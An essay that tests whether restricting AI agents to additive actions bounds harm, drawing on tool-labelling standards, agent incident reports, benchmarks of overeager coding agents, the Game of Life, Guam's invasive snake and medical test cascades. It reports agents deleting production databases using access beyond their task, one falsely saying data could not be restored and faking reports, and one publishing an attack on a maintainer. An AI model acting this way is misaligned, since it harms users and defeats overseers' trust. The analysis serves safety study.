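# Can an AI limited to additive actions still cause serious harm?

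## The argument for an AI that only adds

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It may search a mailbox, write to a database, run a command or send a message. Whoever sets up an agent has to decide what it may do without asking. One possible rule is that it may add things, such as records, messages, findings, tests or code, but never delete or overwrite anything. This rule is attractive because the best-known accidents with agents have been deletions. Does it also limit the harm an agent can do?

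A medical practice might run an office assistant on these terms. The assistant may file notes in patients' records, send reminders and propose tests to the doctors. It may not remove a note, change what a nurse wrote or cancel an appointment. When it gets something wrong, it has to add a second note that corrects the first. This is less convenient, but the old records all stay in place, doctors can ignore proposed tests they find pointless, and no one at the practice expects anything worse than clutter.

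An action is *additive* if, under a stated description of the world, it creates or appends something and deletes or overwrites nothing. The description matters because adding a row to a table leaves every old row intact but changes the number of rows, so whether the action is additive depends on whether the description includes the row count. An *add-only rule* limits an agent to additive actions.

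### Agents, states and side effects

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical score. The program is called the *agent*. The *state* is the condition of the world at one moment, and an *action* is anything the agent does that may change the state. Doing nothing also counts as an action, called a *no-op* (for "no operation"), which researchers can use as a baseline for the others. The score is the *reward*, and training pushes the agent towards actions that collect more of it over time.

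An agent may damage things that its reward leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change the agent causes that its task did not require. A designer can take away reward for broken vases, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything worth protecting. The paper therefore considers penalizing change in general. An *impact measure* is a formula that scores how much an agent's action changes the world. The designer can subtract this score from the reward or give the agent a limited impact budget.

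Penalizing an agent for changing its surroundings requires a baseline against which to measure change. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent will resist changes that have nothing to do with it, including other people's everyday activities. Comparing instead with a world in which the agent stayed passive avoids this problem, but passivity can be hard to define. For example, a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box is not passive in any useful sense. These proposals all aimed to "prevent or at least bound the incidental harm" that an agent does to its surroundings.

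An add-only rule has the same aim but is much cruder. It removes a class of actions without measuring their effects, and a developer can often impose it by giving the agent tools that lack a delete function. The 2016 argument about side effects does not quite support this rule. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) argues that side effects will be bad on average because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want, so disturbing it will more often make things worse than better. That is a reason for caution about any change, including additions. A robot that fills an office with boxes has changed the office as surely as one that breaks a vase, so a rule that forbids only the breakage needs a further argument.

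### Tools that carry a label

The software that agents run on already distinguishes adding from destroying. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A *server* offers the tools, such as one that reads from a database and another that deletes it. A *client* is the application the user works in, and it forwards the agent's calls. Since March 2025, the standard has let servers attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool. MCP's maintainers explained the purpose of each label in a March 2026 post.

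| Label | What it records | Assumed if missing | What a client can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No | Skip the confirmation step |
| Destructive | Whether the tool's changes are destructive, as opposed to additive | Yes | Warn the user before the call |
| Idempotent | Whether repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure |
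| Open-world | Whether the tool reaches outside systems | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content |

The Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines a tool whose destructive label is "false" as one that "performs only additive updates". Clients most often use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. If a user asks an agent to clear out old files and the agent selects the deletion tool, the client lists the files on screen before the tool runs. A company can also use the label in a policy, such as one that requires approval for destructive tools. The maintainers insist that all four labels are hints. A server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files with it, so they tell developers to rely on network controls and sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments for running software, for real guarantees.

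Labels of this kind apply the older worry about side effects to a new setting, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) makes that connection explicitly. Its experiments also support using the labels. Models that had learned to ask for confirmation without ever seeing the labels tied the habit to the names of particular tools, and lost much of it when given new ones.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on the publicly listed servers that could be reached in July 2026. About two-thirds of the tools (65.8%) are labeled as either destructive or not destructive, but most of these are read-only, and the label has no meaning for a tool that changes nothing. Only 12.9% of all tools have a label that applies, with 3.1% labeled destructive and a little under 10% labeled additive. One publisher supplied 45% of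 the tools, but excluding them barely changes the share with an applicable label (11.7%) or the share labeled destructive (3.2%). Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools to check whether they behaved as labeled.

Clients use the distinction even less than servers do. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced what 41 popular open-source clients and developer kits do by default when an agent calls an ordinary tool. Thirty-two have no approval step, seven ask the user, and one hands the decision to a language model. Only OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, decides from the tool's labels. It lets a non-destructive tool run without asking only if the tool also stays inside a closed system, so an additive tool that reaches the outside world still needs a person's consent. Yao and colleagues estimate that if every client asked before using any tool not marked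 read-only or non-destructive, the share of cases in which a destructive tool can run unapproved would fall from 60.7% to 5.4% for the 25 end-user applications in their sample. Users would also face many more questions about harmless tools.

### Why deletion drew the attention

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives. The deletion happened during a "code freeze" meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told him that restoring the data would not work (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced new safeguards, including automatic separation of development and live databases.

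In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, erased the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, and seemed to have erased the backups too. Tom's Hardware reported that this took nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, published an account by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had been working on an unrelated problem when it found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. It used the token to send a single deletion command through an older interface. Railway's dashboard already delayed every such deletion for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the older interface did not. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to the older interface. The delay makes deletion reversible, which protects the data while still letting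 the agent delete things.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, including 72 that did harm outside a test or demonstration. Data loss was the most frequent harm, with 32 cases, compared with ten each for leaked data and for agents that broke out of their confines. In 62 of the 72, there was no attacker and the agent was simply carrying out its task. The paper also describes an offline reconstruction of the Replit incident in which the project's test suite shares a database with the live site, so an agent that runs the tests to check its own repair wipes the live records. Models then on the market did this in about half of the sessions, but never in the 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database. This matters for any add-only rule because running the tests does not look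 like a deletion, and a filter that only searches the agent's commands for the word "delete" would have allowed it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 reported incidents and exploits involving agents and files, provides the most direct evidence of what an add-only rule would prevent. Writing to files, such as replacing real content with generated data or cutting source files to zero bytes, accounted for 44% of cases. Deletion accounted for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. If nearly all the harmful writes were overwrites, a strictly enforced add-only rule would have stopped about four fifths of these cases, which is a strong point in its favour. It would not have stopped the leaks, because leaking a secret does not require deleting or overwriting anything.

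Such counts are skewed towards harm that people notice. People will notice a missing database within minutes, but a misleading record may sit unread for a year. The Replit case involved both. According to NDTV, Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs by creating fake data and fake reports, which an add-only rule would have allowed.

In controlled tests, coding agents delete things without permission and also overstep in ways that delete nothing. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark for actions that go beyond what the user asked for on a harmless task. In its opening example, the user wants to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent removes the junk and asks about the rest, but three of the four products tested deleted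 the passwords. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, agents took at least one out-of-scope action in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model inside it. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in a product that stops to ask and in 27.7% in a more permissive one. An add-only rule would prevent only some of this overstepping, because the benchmark counts any unauthorised write and some unauthorised reading.

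Another benchmark, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), separates additions from changes to existing code more clearly. Coding agents created unrequested draft or test files in up to 10.33% of cases and made unintended changes to the body of existing code in up to 59.33%. For these agents, at least, unintended changes were the more frequent fault.

### The five premises

All this makes a good case against letting agents delete freely. It does not yet show that an agent which only adds is safe. For that one needs an argument, and the most natural one has five premises:

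1. An additive action destroys nothing.
2. People can ignore or withdraw whatever the agent adds.
3. A correct and useful addition leaves nobody worse off.
4. Additions use up nothing that others need.
5. If each addition is harmless, all of them together are harmless.

The conclusion is that the harm an agent can do under an add-only rule has a bound.

Suppose the assistant at the medical practice files a note. Filing it destroys nothing (1). If the note is wrong or useless, someone can disregard or remove it (2), and if it is correct and useful, nobody is worse off for having it (3). Writing it took nothing that anyone else needed (4). The note is therefore harmless, as is every later note, and by premise 5 so are all the notes together. Read strictly, the argument proves that the notes do no harm at all, which is stronger than its conclusion. A careful defender would claim only that each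 addition may take a moment to read or use a little disk space, and that the total stays small and easy to foresee.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition if we read it as a claim about the action itself. After an addition, every file, record or object on the chosen list is still there with its old content. Accountants follow the same principle when they correct a wrong entry by adding a new one and leaving the first in place. The premise does not cover what an addition makes possible later. Amodei and colleagues would prefer that their robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. Bringing in the bucket adds something to the room without breaking anything, but it makes later damage possible.

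Premise 2 is appealing because nobody can consult a deleted record, while people can ignore an unneeded one. On its most plausible reading, the premise is that the recipient can disregard an addition with almost no trouble, or that somebody can remove it and restore the previous state. A person or a system with wider powers would have to do the removing, because the agent cannot withdraw anything without breaking its own rule. The premise fits a note in a file, which is easy to retract, better than a message that someone has read. Yao and colleagues class tools that send messages as destructive, alongside tools that delete. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an offer that a company withdraws after a supplier has already acted on it.

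In premise 3, "worse off" has to mean worse off than the person would have been had the agent done nothing. Otherwise the agent would be blamed for misfortunes it had no part in. The premise covers only additions that are both correct and useful, so false alarms and padding fall under premise 2. Read this way, the premise fits common sense, and it is hard at first to see how such an addition could hurt anyone. A patient who receives a true and relevant finding still has every option that was open before, including carrying on as if nothing had happened, and can now choose among them with better knowledge.

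Digital goods make premise 4 plausible. One more file on a disk leaves room for millions of others, and copying a report takes nothing away from the original. The premise is therefore best read as allowing an addition to use resources as long as nobody runs short. This condition can fail even inside a computer. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, agents unnecessarily exhausted their environment's resources in up to 35.17% of cases. At the medical practice, doctors' time and free appointments are scarce, and they remain scarce when notes become easier to produce.

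Premise 5 moves from single actions to all of them at once, and a little notation helps. Write $h(a)$ for the harm that an addition $a$ does by itself, and $H(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ for the harm that $n$ additions do together. The premise follows if harms never do more than sum:

$$H(a_1,\dots,a_n) \le h(a_1)+\dots+h(a_n).$$

When every term on the right is zero, the left side cannot exceed zero. In the cautious version, where each addition may cause harm of up to some small amount $\varepsilon$, the total is at most $n\varepsilon$. This bound is useful only if something also limits $n$, which an add-only rule does not do. The inequality holds for unrelated additions, such as two notes in the files of two different patients, but fails when additions draw on the same limited resource. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that plans a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros and books a 900-euro flight and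 a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Either booking alone would have fitted the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

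## What makes an action additive

Premise 1 is that an additive action destroys nothing. Whether this is true depends on which things we list as existing before the action, and on how long afterward we check that they still exist.

Describe the state of the world as a set $S$ of items. For the assistant at the medical practice, the items could be the notes in patients' records, each with its text, its author and the time of filing. An action takes the world from $S$ to a new state $S'$, and it is additive if the new state contains every earlier item:

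$$S \subseteq S'.$$

Filing a note passes this test, but editing one fails because it removes the old note from the set and adds a different one. Doing nothing passes trivially, since $S'=S$. A sequence of additive actions is also additive, because if $S_0 \subseteq S_1$ and $S_1 \subseteq S_2$, then $S_0 \subseteq S_2$. Even after the assistant files ten thousand notes, all the original notes will still be there unless someone else removes them.

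### Four properties that are easy to confuse with it

An action can be additive without having any of the four other properties that make additive actions seem safe to try.

| Property | What it requires | Additive, but lacks the property | Has the property, but is not additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone can restore the old state | Posting a letter | Renaming a file |
| Read-only | Nothing changes, so $S'=S$ | Filing a note | No example exists under a single description |
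| Low-impact | The change is small by some stated measure | Releasing a predator on an island | Deleting a blank duplicate |
| Idempotent | Doing it twice gives the same result as doing it once | Paying an invoice | Deleting a file |

Whether an action can be reversed depends on who is trying to reverse it. Railway's customers can undo a delayed deletion, but an add-only agent cannot undo even its own additions.

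Reading can be treated as an additive action that adds nothing, but only if we ignore the traces it leaves. If an assistant opens a new laboratory result to summarise it, the result stays intact but loses its "unread" mark, and a doctor who relies on that mark may never look at it. A read-only tool can also enable harm. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers point out that the risk of an email search depends on the agent's other tools, because an agent that can also send data out can leak what it finds.

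The invoice example in the last row comes from Trofimov and Novikov. An agent pays, the confirmation never arrives, and the agent pays again. Nothing has been deleted from the ledger, but the supplier has been paid twice. Set notation can hide this mistake, because adding an item a second time leaves a set unchanged: $S\cup\{x\}\cup\{x\}=S\cup\{x\}$. Real systems usually give each entry its own number or time, so the second payment counts as a new item. Giving the *intended* payment an identifier lets the receiving system recognise the second attempt as a repeat. Deletion doesn't need this safeguard, because there is nothing left to delete on a second attempt.

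Writing each count on its own line is additive in the sense used here, but adding one to a counter is not, because the new total replaces the old one.

### The label depends on the description

If the items are only file names, an agent can overwrite every file with zeros and still pass the test. Most people would call that a bad description and include the files' contents too. Other cases are harder to settle, because the same action passes the test under one sensible description and fails it under another.

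Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of the same data on several machines, records a deletion by adding a timestamped marker called a *tombstone*. Queries then ignore any version of the deleted value older than the marker, as Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones* explains. Simply erasing the value would be unreliable. Suppose three machines each hold the value A, and one is offline when the other two erase it. When the third comes back, a routine repair treats A as missing from the other two and copies it back to them. Engineers call the restored value a zombie. A tombstone prevents this, because the repair copies the tombstone to the third machine.

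Writing a tombstone adds data to the files on disk, but anyone querying the database no longer finds the old value. In Apache Cassandra, routine clean-up can discard both the tombstone and the data it covers after a grace period, which is ten days by default. An agent that could only insert tombstones could therefore cause the database to erase data permanently.

Amazon's cloud storage service, S3, uses a similar device when a customer has turned on version history. According to AWS's *Working with delete markers*, an ordinary delete request leaves the object in place and puts a marker on top of it, and ordinary requests for the object then return a "not found" error. This "delete" command is additive if the system is described by listing every stored version, but a rule based on command names would forbid it. A rule based on stored versions would allow an agent to place markers but not to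 remove them. Since AWS's *Managing delete markers* explains that an object is restored by deleting its marker, such an agent could hide a customer's whole archive and be unable to bring back any of it.

Outside databases, too, adding something can take away access. A new lock on the practice's medicine cupboard adds an object to the building, but fewer people can then open the cupboard. A new rule that blocks a user's account in a computer system also removes access, without any added hardware.

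Making the description complete makes the problem worse. Suppose there are $n$ yes-or-no facts, and the description includes either each fact or its negation, such as "the cupboard has a lock" or "the cupboard has no lock". Every state then has exactly $n$ items. If $S \subseteq S'$ and both sets have $n$ items, they are the same set. The add-only rule therefore forbids any action that changes the state. It can permit additions only if the description leaves out at least some absences.

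Somebody therefore has to choose what goes on the list. Listing stored records makes the rule easy to enforce, since software can compare them before and after each action. Listing what people can find, open and use would forbid the tombstone and the lock, but also a lot of ordinary work, such as booking a patient into the last free appointment, and software couldn't enforce the rule by comparing files. In practice an add-only rule will nearly always be about records, so premise 1 is true of records and open to doubt about everything else.

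### When the world reacts

In the cases so far, the loss under the second description is immediate. An addition can also pass the test at first and cause losses later, as when a new species arrives on an island.

The brown treesnake reached Guam by accident in the 1940s. The population had at most ten founders, and possibly only one, a pregnant female, according to Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*. On the day the snake arrived, Guam gained one species and lost none. Within a few decades it had spread across the island. Rogers, Buhle and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption*, report that it wiped out ten of the twelve native forest bird species and left the other two too rare to play their part in the forest. *Biology and impacts of Pacific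 island invasive species* (2007) counts all native breeding birds, including those that live outside the forest, and puts the loss at 13 of 22 species.

The losses then affected species the snake does not eat. About 70% of Guam's tree species bear fleshy fruit suited to dispersal by birds. Rogers and colleagues studied two of these species on Guam and on three nearby islands that still have birds. For one of them, the average seed landed 0.73 metres from its parent tree on Guam, compared with 5.37 metres on the other islands. Seedlings close to a parent tree are less likely to survive. Seeds that had probably passed through a bird also germinated two to four times as often as whole fruits. The team combined these effects in a model and estimated that the loss of birds had cut the number of new seedlings by 61% to 92%. These figures cover only two species, which the team chose partly because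 they were still common enough to study. However, both are typical of the island's main trees in having small seeds and no special relationship with one kind of bird.

People were slow to notice this addition and have not been able to reverse it. Yackel Adams and colleagues report that on a fenced plot where researchers had marked every snake, a standard night's search had a 7% chance of finding any particular one. In 2017 Rogers and colleagues judged that clearing the whole island of snakes was not feasible.

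A snake is a predator, so an observer in the 1940s might have foreseen trouble. The Game of Life removes that complication, because there every item is identical and the rules are short enough to follow by hand. It is a game without players that the mathematician John Conway devised and Gardner introduced to readers of *Scientific American* in 1970. The board is a grid of squares called cells, each either alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all cells change at the same moment. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, which turns the game into a testing ground for AI agents, give the rules as follows:

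- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- A live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies.
- Every other cell stays as it is.

Four live cells in a two-by-two square form a *block*. Each has the other three as neighbours, so all four survive. No dead cell next to the block touches more than two of its cells, so no new cells come alive, and the block lasts for ever unless other cells disturb it.

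Adding one live cell against the right-hand side of the block, level with the top row, is an additive action because the set of live cells grows from four to five and still contains the original four. At the next step, the two cells on the left of the block still have three live neighbours each and survive. The two on the right both touch the new cell, one along an edge and the other at a corner, so they now have four live neighbours each and die.

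The new cell has two neighbours and survives. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and come alive: the one above the top right corner of the block, and the one directly below the added cell. Here is the whole history, with `#` for a live cell and a dot for a dead one:

```
Step 0    Step 1    Step 2    Step 3    Step 4
. . .     . # .     . # .     . # .     . . .
# # #     # . #     # . #     . # .     . . .
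# # .     # . #     . . .     . . .     . . .
```

The number of live cells goes 5, 5, 3, 2, 0. Someone who only counted cells would see no change after the first step, because two births offset two deaths. By the fourth step, both the block and the cell that disturbed it are gone. *Polyomino*, an article in the online Game of Life encyclopedia LifeWiki, lists the same shape as the "P-pentomino" and gives the same lifespan.

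The result depends on where the new cell goes. If one empty column separates it from the block, the pattern settles after two steps into a beehive, a stable ring of six cells. Two of the block's original cells are dead, but the board has more live cells than before. If two empty columns separate them, the added cell dies of isolation at the next step and the block is unchanged. All three actions are additive and add an identical cell to the same board, and the fatal one differs only in where the cell goes.

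A stricter definition could require every *later* state to contain the original items too. That would rule out the fatal move, but the agent would also be held responsible for losses it didn't cause. If the practice shreds its records after ten years, filing a note today would count as destructive. A fair test has to compare what happens after the addition with what would have happened without it. That requires a prediction about the world, and the add-only rule was attractive because it didn't require one.

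### Harmful content and harmless-looking additions

Some additions are harmful because of what they contain. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. The AI Incident Database dates the post to 11 February.

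The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and describes supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words. A file that set the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down." Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI.

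Whichever is right, publishing the attack deleted nothing. The agent also posted an apology, but the attack remained online, so a reader could find it without seeing the apology.

In July 2026, an agent in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) submitted harmful code to a real software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI's *Incident Report* records no resulting real-world harm.

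Both incidents show that an add-only agent can cause harm, but a defender of the rule could reasonably reply that nobody proposed it as the only safeguard. The rule would deal with deletions, while a person or a second program could read each post or piece of code before it goes out and catch bad content, as the maintainer did.

That reply does not cover additions that look fine to a reviewer. Reviewing content catches harm that depends only on the item added. In the Game of Life, the harm depends on both the item and the state it is added to, so a reviewer who saw only the new cell would have to approve all three placements or none.

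Adding a file can break existing software. A Python program that needs random numbers usually loads a standard module called `random`, and Python looks for it first in the program's own folder. If an agent adds a correct file there and happens to name it `random.py`, the program loads that file instead and may stop working, even though the standard module is unchanged. A reviewer could read every line of the new file and find no fault, because the problem is that another program expects a different file under that name.

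A reviewer who knew all of $S$ and could work out how it would react would catch such cases. On a small grid, this takes a minute by hand. In a large codebase or a busy medical practice, nobody knows the whole system, and these additions are the hard case for the rule.

### What the rule does guarantee

For all this, an add-only rule delivers something valuable. If the description covers the practice's records and software enforces the rule, then $S_0 \subseteq S_1 \subseteq \dots \subseteq S_n$, and no action of the agent's removes a record. When each record also carries the time $\tau(x)$ at which it arrived, anyone can reconstruct the records as they stood at an earlier moment $t$:

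$$S_t=\{x\in S_n : \tau(x)\le t\}.$$

Under such a rule, Lemkin could have separated his real entries from the Replit agent's fake ones by filtering out everything that was added after a given hour.

The guarantee holds only if the system sets the timestamps itself, because an agent that could set them could backdate a false record and insert it into the reconstruction. Automatic clean-up also has to follow the rule. Many systems cap the size of a log and drop the oldest lines when it fills up, so an agent that writes enough lines can push out the early ones without deleting anything itself. Cassandra's clean-up is another example. The formula also restores only the records, which may no longer match the world, so recovering a complete list of Guam's birds from 1940 would not bring back the birds lost since then.

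Even when every condition is met, people may struggle to find what has survived. Suppose the practice has 200 notes that matter and the assistant files 20 unimportant ones each day. After a year there are 7,500 notes, and fewer than 3% of them matter. Search won't help a doctor who doesn't know that a note exists. In Amazon's storage service, an object under a delete marker disappears from the ordinary listing. It appears only when someone asks to see every version, and a user who gets a "not found" error may have no reason to ask.

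## When other people act on what was added

Premise 2 is that people can ignore or withdraw whatever the agent adds. Decision theory strongly supports the part about ignoring. A rational person should never expect to do worse for having free information, because anyone who finds it useless can carry on as before. The British mathematician I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

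### Why free information should not hurt

Suppose a doctor must choose one act from a fixed list, such as treating a patient or waiting. Let $u(a,s)$ be how good the outcome is if the doctor does $a$ and the patient's true condition is $s$. The doctor does not know $s$, so they give each possible condition a probability and pick the act with the highest *expected utility*, the average of $u$ weighted by those probabilities. Before choosing, the doctor may look at a test result, which will be exactly one of $E_1,\dots,E_k$. Let $U(a\mid E_i)$ be the expected utility of $a$ given the result $E_i$.

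A doctor who does not look has to pick a single act to cover every possible result. The best such act is worth

$$V_{\text{without}}=\max_a \sum_i P(E_i)\,U(a\mid E_i).$$

A doctor who looks can choose a different act for each result, which is worth

$$V_{\text{with}}=\sum_i P(E_i)\,\max_a U(a\mid E_i).$$

Let $a^*$ be the act the doctor would have chosen without looking. For any result, the best act given that result is at least as good as $a^*$, because $a^*$ is still an option. Averaging over the results gives $V_{\text{with}}\ge V_{\text{without}}$. The gain is positive whenever some possible result would make another act better than $a^*$.

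In an invented example, 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of a disease. Untreated, the disease reduces a patient's wellbeing by 10 units. Treatment always works, but its side effects reduce wellbeing by 2 units, even in healthy people. Without a test, the best policy is to treat nobody, for a total loss of 1,000 units. A harmless test detects 90 of the 100 ill patients and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Treating the 180 who test positive leads to a loss of 360 units, and the ten missed cases add another 100, so the total loss falls to 460.

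This is a gain on average, but the 90 healthy patients who test positive end up worse off, because without the test the doctor would have left them alone.

The proof depends on four conditions:

- The information costs nothing. Any money, time or worry that comes with it has to come off $V_{\text{with}}$.
- The person who receives it responds ideally, which means revising the probabilities correctly and then choosing the best act.
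- There is only one decision-maker. The same $u$ appears in both formulas, and nobody else behaves differently because the information exists.
- The decision-maker is free to ignore the result, so $a^*$ stays on the list.

If the same test is given to 10,000 patients whose risk is only 1 in 1,000, ten of them are ill and the test catches nine, but it also flags 999 healthy people. Fewer than 1% of those who test positive have the disease, so an ideal doctor would ignore the result, and the total cost would be 100 units, the same as without the test. If the doctor feels bound to treat every positive result, the total rises to 2,026 units, about twenty times as much. The test is still free and as accurate as before, so the increase comes from the doctor feeling unable to leave a positive result untreated.

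### Cascades in medicine

Doctors face this problem with *incidental findings*, test results that call for a response but are unrelated to the reason for the test. A chest scan for a suspected broken rib might show a small spot on the lung. Such a finding can set off a *cascade* of further tests, visits and treatments.

Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, asked internists (doctors who treat adults) about their experience of cascades. They emailed 991 members of an American College of Physicians panel, and 376 eligible doctors completed the survey, a response rate of 44.7% under a standard formula that allows for people who would not have qualified. They weighted the answers to match the College's membership.

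Nearly all the doctors (99.4%) had seen cascades among their patients, and 86.7% said that cascades had harmed patients. The harm was most often psychological (68.4%), the burden of treatment (65.4%) or financial (57.5%), but 15.6% of the doctors reported physical harm. Most had seen a cascade lead to an invasive test (77.2%), and about half had seen one lead to a hospital stay. Many of the doctors (69.1%) also said that cascades had wasted their own time and effort.

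These are percentages of doctors, so they do not mean that 86.7% of cascades do harm. The survey also relied on doctors' memories, and those with a bad experience to report may have been more likely to answer. It had no comparison group of similar patients without an incidental finding.

Cascades also do good. In the same survey, 90.9% of the doctors had seen one uncover something important that they could act on, and 59.0% had seen one uncover a cancer. But fruitless cascades were more common. 31.1% of the doctors saw one at least monthly, compared with 14.8% for cascades with an important result. When the doctors described their latest cascade, they reported harm to the patient or to themselves in 81.8% of the cascades that found something important and 86.5% of those that did not.

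Their reasons for following up show why a finding is hard to ignore. Of the doctors who had pursued their latest incidental finding, 59.1% said it had seemed clinically important, which is what Good's ideal decision-maker would consider. Doctors could give more than one reason, and 43.7% cited the norms of their practice or community, 30.8% feared being sued, and 20.1% said the patient had asked. The fear of lawsuits has some basis, since about one in five of the doctors had faced a malpractice suit, and 11.4% of those had faced one over a missed follow-up.

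A doctor who orders a scan to avoid a lawsuit may be acting rationally, but the doctor's interests differ from the patient's. The proof no longer applies, because it compares two values of a single $u$, and here one person makes the choice while another has the biopsy. Doing nothing carried no legal risk before the finding arrived, but now it means ignoring something on file.

*Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) used insurance claims to measure what such follow-up costs. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through sensors on the skin. It is quick and painless, and it cost Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, about $50. Some doctors order one before cataract surgery, although good evidence shows that routine tests before this low-risk operation do not improve the outcome.

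The study covered 110,183 Medicare patients without known heart disease who had cataract surgery in 2014 or 2015. Before surgery, 12,408 of them had an electrocardiogram. Within 90 days, 15.9% of that group had at least one event that could be part of a cascade, such as another heart test or a visit to a cardiologist, and a quarter of those patients had four or more.

Older people often have heart tests anyway, so Ganguli and colleagues compared these patients with others who had no electrocardiogram. After adjusting for age, illness and other differences, they found 5 to 11 extra events per 100 patients, depending on which later tests they counted. The extra care cost about $35 million a year across Medicare, roughly ten times the $3.3 million spent on the electrocardiograms. Treatment rose by only a third of a case per 100 patients, so nearly all the extra care was tests and visits.

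The study was not an experiment, and doctors may have ordered electrocardiograms for patients who already worried them. The spending data suggest this, since total Medicare spending was $1,707 higher per patient in the electrocardiogram group, three times the $565 that the team could link to heart-related follow-up. The claims also do not record whether the later care helped anyone. Still, a cascade was more likely where there were more cardiologists and when a heart specialist had performed the test, so what happens to a patient after the same test seems to depend partly on who is nearby to respond. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing*, another study of Medicare claims, links cascades to electrocardiograms and urine tests that healthy older people received at annual check-ups.

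A comparison at UK Biobank, a research project with 500,000 volunteers, is closer to the choice someone makes when setting up an AI assistant, because it varied how many findings were passed on. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) describes how the project checked the body, heart and brain scans of its first 1,000 imaging volunteers using two methods in parallel. Under limited flagging, the radiographer who operated the scanner reported anything alarming they happened to notice, and a radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) checked it. Under full review, a radiologist examined every scan. The project then wrote to each volunteer with a possible serious problem and followed up what happened.

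| | Limited flagging | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with a possible serious problem | 18 | 179 |
| Serious final diagnosis | 5 | 21 |
| False positive | 13 | 158 |

A false positive here is an alarm that did not lead to a serious diagnosis, and the 158 include three people whose diagnosis remained uncertain. Full review found 16 additional serious conditions, including lung tumours and aneurysms, but it also produced 145 additional false positives, about nine for each additional serious diagnosis.

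All 166 volunteers for whom the team had information contacted their family doctor, as the letter advised, and 90% of those with follow-up data went on to have tests, referrals or treatment. Twelve people without a serious diagnosis had an invasive procedure or an operation, as did eleven people with a serious diagnosis. Fewer people followed such advice in a brain-imaging study cited in *A Just Standard* (Graham, Hallowell and Savulescu, 2021), where 63% of the participants told to see a doctor did so.

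Whether nine false alarms are too many depends on how much it helps to find a tumour early, and Gibson and colleagues could not say how much it did.

Some of the 21 serious conditions might never have caused trouble (overdiagnosis). The family doctors who answered the survey thought that 41 of 75 patients with a false positive had benefited overall and 34 had been harmed overall. Of the 145 volunteers who replied, 142 were glad to have been told. One volunteer, who had a serious condition and faced a dangerous operation, wrote, "I feel as if I was mugged by medical technology."

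UK Biobank chose limited flagging for the rest of the study. *Factors associated with potentially serious incidental findings and with serious final diagnoses* reports that only 1.6% of the next 6,334 volunteers had a possible serious problem. The final diagnosis was serious for about a third of those, compared with 12% under full review.

### How many tests language models recommend

An AI assistant that proposes tests more readily will start more cascades. Most of the recent evidence suggests that language models propose tests more readily than doctors do, although the studies used models now well behind the best available.

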